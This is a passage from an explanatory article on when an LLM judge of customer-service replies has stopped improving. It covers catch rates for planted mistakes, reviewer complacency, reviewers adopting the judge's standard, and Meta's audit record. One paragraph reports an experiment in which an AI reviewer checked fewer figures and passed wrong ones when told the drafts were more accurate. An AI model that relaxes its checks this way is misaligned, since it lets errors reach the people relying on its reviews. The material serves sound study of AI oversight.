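For a *T* of 0.99, this limit is about four points. At 0.90, it is 44 points, which is too loose to be useful. If the shop's judge fails a fifth of replies, a kappa of 0.99 means that only about six verdicts in 2,000 have changed. The proof doesn't rely on labels, so the check takes little work. But the check limits only how much the score changed, and a judge that never learns anything has a kappa of 1 with its previous version. Ten updates could also each lower the score a little and stay within the limit.

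Verdicts can also stop changing because new corrections barely affect the judge. If a tool fills the prompt with a few corrections drawn at random from a large store, it will rarely include a new one, and the judge will hardly change even if it still makes many mistakes.

The shop should compare versions on replies sampled at random from recent traffic, because *Impact of Stop Sets on Stopping Active Learning for Text Classification* (2022) warns that agreement between versions on a biased set may not hold for the rest of the data. A high kappa on the random sample is a sign that another round of the same updates is unlikely to achieve much.

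### Fewer corrections

A fall in corrections is the most tempting sign of convergence, but reviewers correct only the mistakes they notice. The shop can measure how many they notice by planting some:

1. It takes old replies with settled verdicts, preferably ones that the judge really got wrong.
2. It mixes them, unmarked, into the reviewers' ordinary batches with the wrong verdict attached.
3. It counts how many the reviewers correct. This is the catch rate.
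4. It removes the planted cases before calculating the correction rate or updating the judge.

Dividing the correction rate by the catch rate gives an estimate of the judge's error rate. Suppose these are the results:

| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that reviewers corrected | 10% | 4% |
| Planted mistakes that they caught | 80% | 40% |
| Estimated error rate | 12.5% | 10% |
| Mistakes that they missed, as a share of all verdicts | 2.5% | 6% |

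Corrections fell by 60%, but the estimated error rate fell only from 12.5% to 10%. Even that drop is doubtful, because its standard error is about 2.8 points if reviewers read 1,000 ordinary verdicts and 50 planted mistakes each time. Meanwhile, the share of verdicts that are wrong and go uncorrected has more than doubled.

The estimate assumes that reviewers never change a correct verdict. If they wrongly change 1% of correct verdicts, the estimated error rates become 11.4% and 7.7%, so the shop should also plant some correct verdicts to measure how often this happens. The estimate also assumes that planted mistakes are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier to spot, the catch rate will be too high and the judge will look better than it is.

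### Why reviewers catch less as the judge improves

Reviewers can miss more without becoming lazy, because people overlook things more often when those things are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found this in breast cancer screening (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013). Over nine months, they slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers during normal work, where cancer is rare, than in that session.

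How quickly the shop plants mistakes therefore affects the result. If 10% of the judge's verdicts are wrong, adding 50 mistakes to a batch of 1,000 raises the share to about 14%. This could make reviewers more alert than usual, so the shop should plant mistakes slowly. Planting is also better for measuring how well reviewers catch mistakes than for helping them catch more. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that adding such test cases did not lead to more cancers being detected than having two people read each scan.

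Trust in the judge can have a similar effect. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a person who checks an AI's work and weighs the time spent checking against the cost of a missed mistake. In this model, the best checking time is

*V* = *κ* ln(*q* / *q*\*), where *q*\* = *κ* / (*c* − *R*)

*κ* is the average time it takes to find a mistake when there is one, *q* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the number of minutes lost when a mistake is missed, and *R* is the time it takes to fix one. As *q* falls, a sensible reviewer checks less, and the share of work with a missed mistake stays at *q*\*. When *q* falls below *q*\*, checking is no longer worthwhile.

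The model suggests that the shop's reviewers have cut back too far. In spring, they missed mistakes in 2.5% of verdicts. If they had adjusted sensibly to an error rate of 10%, they would still miss 2.5%, which means they would catch 75% of mistakes. They caught only 40%. In the model, reviewers catch that share when they believe the judge is wrong only about 4% of the time, which is also the correction rate on the shop's dashboard. Reviewers who see that rate may relax and correct less, which would lower it further.

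Lijo tested the idea only on an AI reviewer checking company figures. Compared with when it was told the truth, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief when told that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. Human reviewers may react less sharply, but the shop still has good reason not to show them the correction rate as a measure of the judge's quality.

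### Reviewers who come to follow the judge

Agreement can also rise because reviewers have adopted the judge's standard. In *Can Large Language Models Automate the Refinement of Cellular Network Specifications?* (2025), eight doctoral students in network security each compared 25 answers with reference answers. They then saw an LLM judge's verdicts and explanations and approved or rejected them. Of the 200 decisions, 163 were consistently in line with the judge's. The researchers suggest that the students and the judge began with different criteria and that the explanations aligned them. The same pattern could also appear if the students deferred to the judge.

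Blind labelling keeps reviewers from copying individual verdicts, but it can't remove habits they formed over months of reading the judge's reasoning. The shop can look for such habits when A, B and C relabel old replies to check whether their standard has changed. They relabel 200 replies that they first labelled blind in March, before they had seen much of the judge's reasoning, and the shop compares both sets of labels with the judge's saved March verdicts.

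The saved verdicts are fixed, so any rise in agreement must come from changes in the reviewers' labels. Suppose the old labels match the March verdicts on 152 replies and the new ones match on 168, because 24 labels changed to match the judge's verdicts and eight stopped matching them. If a change in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.7% of the time.

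The reviewers may have learned something useful from the judge, so a senior colleague should read the 24 cases to check. Until that is clear, the shop shouldn't count rising agreement with A, B and C as progress. This is another reason to base the convergence test on D and E, who never see the judge's verdicts.

### Meta's production study

Luo and Gao give the fullest published record of an evaluator maintained in this way. At Meta, LLM judges assess conversations between customers and businesses' AI agents. The data come from several agents over two and a half years.

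The judge and a human reviewer independently label each sampled conversation. If they agree, their label stands. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning and decides. Top annotators audit a sample of the decisions, and a small group of experts can overrule them. The team then retrains the reviewer, rewrites the guidelines or improves the judge, depending on what caused the disagreement. A mistake shared by the judge and the first reviewer can be caught only if it falls into the audit sample.

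Luo and Gao measure the judge with Youden's J. A model-capability gap is a failure in which the agent could have answered properly but did not, and a knowledge-coverage gap is one in which the business had not supplied the information. The judge's J rose at every audit:

| Audit | Model-capability gaps | Knowledge-coverage gaps |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.518 |
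| Last | 0.550 | 0.686 |
| Human comparison, last audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

At the first audit, the judge detected model-capability gaps no better than chance, although it had been in use for more than a year and each of its parts had looked acceptable. Meta's way of combining the parts may help explain this. The system reports a gap if any of several checks finds a fault, so their false alarms add up, as they do in a long list of rules.

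The human figures are for the paper's "human co-pilot", apparently reviewers helped by the judge, so they don't show how well people would do alone. In judging whether customers' tasks were completed, people and the judge together were right more often than either. For one agent, the combined process was right in 82.1% of cases, compared with 75.6% for the judge and 67.9% for people. For another, it was right in 81.7%, compared with 75.0% for both the judge and people.

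A second set of measurements followed one agent in one locale for four and a half months. The judge's J rose by 0.55 on model capability, 0.28 on failed conversations, 0.20 on full resolution and 0.17 on knowledge coverage. Human reviewers improved too, by between 0.11 and 0.16. Their lead over the judge shrank on all four measures:

| Measure | Human lead at the start | Human lead at the end |
|---|---|---|
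| Model capability | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Failed conversations | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Knowledge coverage | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Full resolution | 0.24 | 0.15 |

People were still well ahead of the judge on knowledge coverage here, whereas the judge was ahead in the separate audits. Luo and Gao conclude that the ranking of people and judge is unstable across samples and over time. The series also contains less information than 138 independent readings would, because each daily reading covers the previous 14 days. It spans only about ten separate fortnights.

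The audits continued for ten more weeks, but the improvement stopped. Every reading changed by 0.05 or less except the judge's J on knowledge coverage, which fell by 0.07, losing about two fifths of its earlier gain. By the shop's definition, this levelling off would not be convergence on most of the measures, because the judge had come close to the human level only on model capability.

The human labels then agreed with the audit reference on every measure. Luo and Gao treat the human reading as unusable from that point, rather than as evidence that the reviewers had become perfect. They don't explain why the labels agreed, but this would happen if the audit labels were no longer independent of the reviewers' labels. The shop can watch for this problem by tracking how often D and E disagree. If the rate drops from 16% to 1% in a month, the shop should find out whether they are still working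 separately before it uses their labels.

The study is observational and comes from one company. Guidelines, judges, reviewers' training and audit samples all changed during the same months, so nobody can tell which caused the improvement. Luo and Gao give no confidence intervals for the differences between people and the judge, and the experts' own labels sometimes needed revision. Still, the study is good evidence that an evaluator in daily use can be far worse than its developers think, and that a judge can improve for a long time and then stop improving before it reaches the human level.

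### Choosing what to do next

If D and E often disagree about the same kind of reply, more corrections will mostly teach the judge one side of an unsettled question, so the shop should settle the criterion first.

If D and E agree well with each other but the judge's agreement with them has levelled off far below that, the shop may need a stronger model or a different update method. In one of Omar and colleagues' datasets, Krippendorff's alpha among the human labels was 0.90. Replacing one human label in three with a model's reduced it to 0.61 at best. Across the study, tuning prompts with GEPA didn't help the smaller models pass more often. They passed in 18.8% of cases with GEPA and 19.8% with an ordinary prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

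A judge that passes the test still needs some auditing. *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommendation system whose developers collect new expert labels at each major version and retrain their judge if its agreement with the experts has dropped substantially. The shop could audit every quarter instead of every month, keep scoring its anchor set between audits, and return to monthly audits after any change to the model, the products or the criteria.

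Rare but serious mistakes need a separate decision. As Lijo points out, showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is at most *q* takes about 3/*q* audited cases with no errors. For a limit of 1% on replies about faulty heaters, that means about 300 such replies. Until the shop has audited that many without finding an error, people should keep checking every reply about faulty heaters.

| What the shop finds | Decision | Next step |
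|---|---|---|
| The judge is below the margin but still improving on new replies, and D and E agree well | Keep correcting | Concentrate on the types of reply where the judge is furthest behind |
| The judge meets all three conditions, and reviewers still catch most planted mistakes | Reduce auditing | Audit quarterly, with anchor checks in between |
| D and E often disagree about the same kind of reply, or reviewers keep reversing their own verdicts on it | Revise the criteria | Settle the rule, relabel the affected replies and restart the test |
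| The new version does clearly worse than an earlier one on the same current replies, overall or on an important type | Roll back | Restore the best earlier version and find the update that caused the loss |
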